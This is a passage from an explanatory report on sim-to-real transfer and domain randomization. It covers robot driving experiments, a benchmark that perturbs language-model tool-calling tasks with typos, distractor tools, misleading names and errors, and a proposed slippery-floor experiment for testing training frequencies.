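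Yu and Liu did not test an undamaged vehicle, but their laboratory runs give a hint of how one might drive. In those runs, the full method drove 1.8 times the length of the course, while two of the other learning methods drove about 1.5 times. The full method was also among the smoothest, so its longer path doesn't necessarily mean timid driving. Yu and Liu also warn that each round of training changes the policy permanently. A vehicle that has adapted to snow may therefore keep driving as if on snow after it returns to a dry floor, but they did not test this.

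### Software agents and faulty tools

A language model that calls software tools can also meet conditions absent from its training. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, treat this as a sim-to-real problem and apply domain randomization to it. They altered 199 tasks from existing benchmarks, each requiring a correct tool call, in 22 ways. Some alterations add typos or reword the text, and others add distractor tools, some with the same name as the correct one. A third group gives tools misleading names or descriptions, such as a name that suggests a tool is fast when its description indicates otherwise. The last group returns an error, such as a timeout, after the model's first call.

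Across 21 models, rewording and typos lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, distractors usually by 10 to 20, errors by about 30 and misleading names by about 40. Larger models were not consistently more robust. Nearly all the models tested were open, with up to 32 billion parameters, and the one closed commercial model, OpenAI's o4-mini, is no longer recent, so the drops may not apply to today's strongest models.

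Zhou and colleagues then trained a model with 3 billion parameters in the usual way, but replaced the 4,000 clean training examples with altered ones. They left out the tool errors on purpose, to see whether robustness would carry over to them. A further version kept about half of the clean examples. Accuracy by type of test was:

| Training examples | Unaltered | Noisy text | Distractor tools | Misleading names | Tool errors |
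|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 64% | 62% | 50% | 19% | 32% |
| Half altered | 66% | 61% | 51% | 29% | 43% |
| All altered | 64% | 63% | 50% | 31% | 41% |

Training on altered examples did not measurably lower accuracy on ordinary tasks, although the margin of error there is about 6.5 points either way.

The alterations do not occur at the same rates as in live use, and Zhou and colleagues did not intend them to. They linked the alterations to problems reported by software developers or to published research, which shows that such failures happen but not how often. In training, each of the 16 alterations was equally common, so three examples in eight had misleading names. In testing, an error always followed the first tool call. If 1 live call in 100 fails, the 9-point gain on tool errors adds about 0.09 points to average accuracy.

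Some of these alterations involve a hidden parameter, as the road and parcel examples do, because the model can't always tell from an error message whether the fault will clear. In the benchmark, calling the correct tool again always earns full credit, even when the message reports invalid or expired credentials. On a live system, that error would usually persist until somebody fixed it. Training on altered examples made the model retry more often. Across the error tests, the cases where it gave up fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 460. Whether this is an improvement in practice depends on how often a retry works and how much harm a wrong call does.

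The misleading names raise a similar problem. As Zhou and colleagues describe the alterations, a suffix that suggests speed or a low price is always on the wrong tool. A model could learn to distrust such names instead of reading the descriptions, and would then perform worse wherever the names are usually accurate. Adding test cases with accurate names would show whether this happens.

### A test that would measure the effect

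None of these experiments compares policies trained with the right and wrong frequencies for a hidden parameter's values. Such a comparison could use modest equipment, such as a small wheeled robot and a bend made of floor panels that look alike, some of them coated to be slippery. A random draw before each run would decide which panel to lay, so the experimenters would know exactly how often the floor is slippery without having to estimate it.

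In the earlier example of a bend, a policy gets 1 point for going fast on a dry panel, −10 for going fast on a slippery one, and nothing for going slowly. Going fast is therefore the better choice if fewer than 1 panel in 11 is slippery. If the true frequency is 5 percent, policies trained at that frequency should learn to go fast and earn 0.45 points per run on average. Policies trained at 50 percent, with everything else the same, should learn to go slowly and earn nothing.

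Testing at the true frequency would waste most runs on dry panels. A series of 100 runs would include about five slippery panels, and 12 percent of such series would include two or fewer. It is better to run each policy 50 times on each kind of panel and average the scores with weights of 0.95 for dry and 0.05 for slippery. This is valid as long as the robot clears its memory between runs and can't tell the panels apart before it commits to a speed. With five policies in each group, the test takes 1,000 runs, or about 17 hours at a minute each.

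The separate scores matter as much as the average. On slippery panels alone, the policies trained at the wrong frequency would score 0 and those trained at the correct frequency −10, so anyone who looked only at the hard conditions would choose the wrong policies. The average alone might not show that a policy can't control a skid. *Physical AI* recommends reporting results for groups of conditions as well as the average.

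The experimenters should define these groups by the panel, not by how badly the runs went. Gilewicz and colleagues give an example of the bias that otherwise results. If a policy has a true success rate of 50 percent on every level and plays each level four times, its success rate on the worst quarter of levels appears to be 19 percent, purely by chance.

The same runs can also test the explanation. If 20 percent of panels were slippery, going fast would lose 1.2 points on average and going slowly would be better, so reweighting the scores to that frequency should reverse the ranking. If the policies trained at 50 percent score worse under both weightings, they are probably just worse at driving, and the experiment gives no evidence about frequencies.

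Comparing SAMPLR with naive grounding requires a track of perhaps ten panels, with the share of slippery panels redrawn for each track from a known distribution. A single bend isn't enough, because the robot has no earlier panels to learn from. SAMPLR's policies should match those of naive grounding on typical tracks and do better on tracks where the robot has already slid several times. The comparison should also include an uncorrected curriculum and importance weighting.

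Errors in the simulator could spoil any of these tests. According to He and Xu, Tan and colleagues found in 2018 that randomization was insufficient for a four-legged robot until they improved their model of its motors. The experimenters should therefore first train one policy only for dry panels and another only for slippery panels, and check that each works on the real floor it was trained for.

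He and Xu graded one claim about transfer from each of 185 robotics papers, which were not a random sample of the field. For 145 of the claims, the paper included a comparison that isolated what had been transferred. Only 15 of those 145 also came with a report of how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication. For the panel test, a repeat by another laboratory would be worth planning from the start. That laboratory would need the same measured friction, the same payoffs and its own robot.
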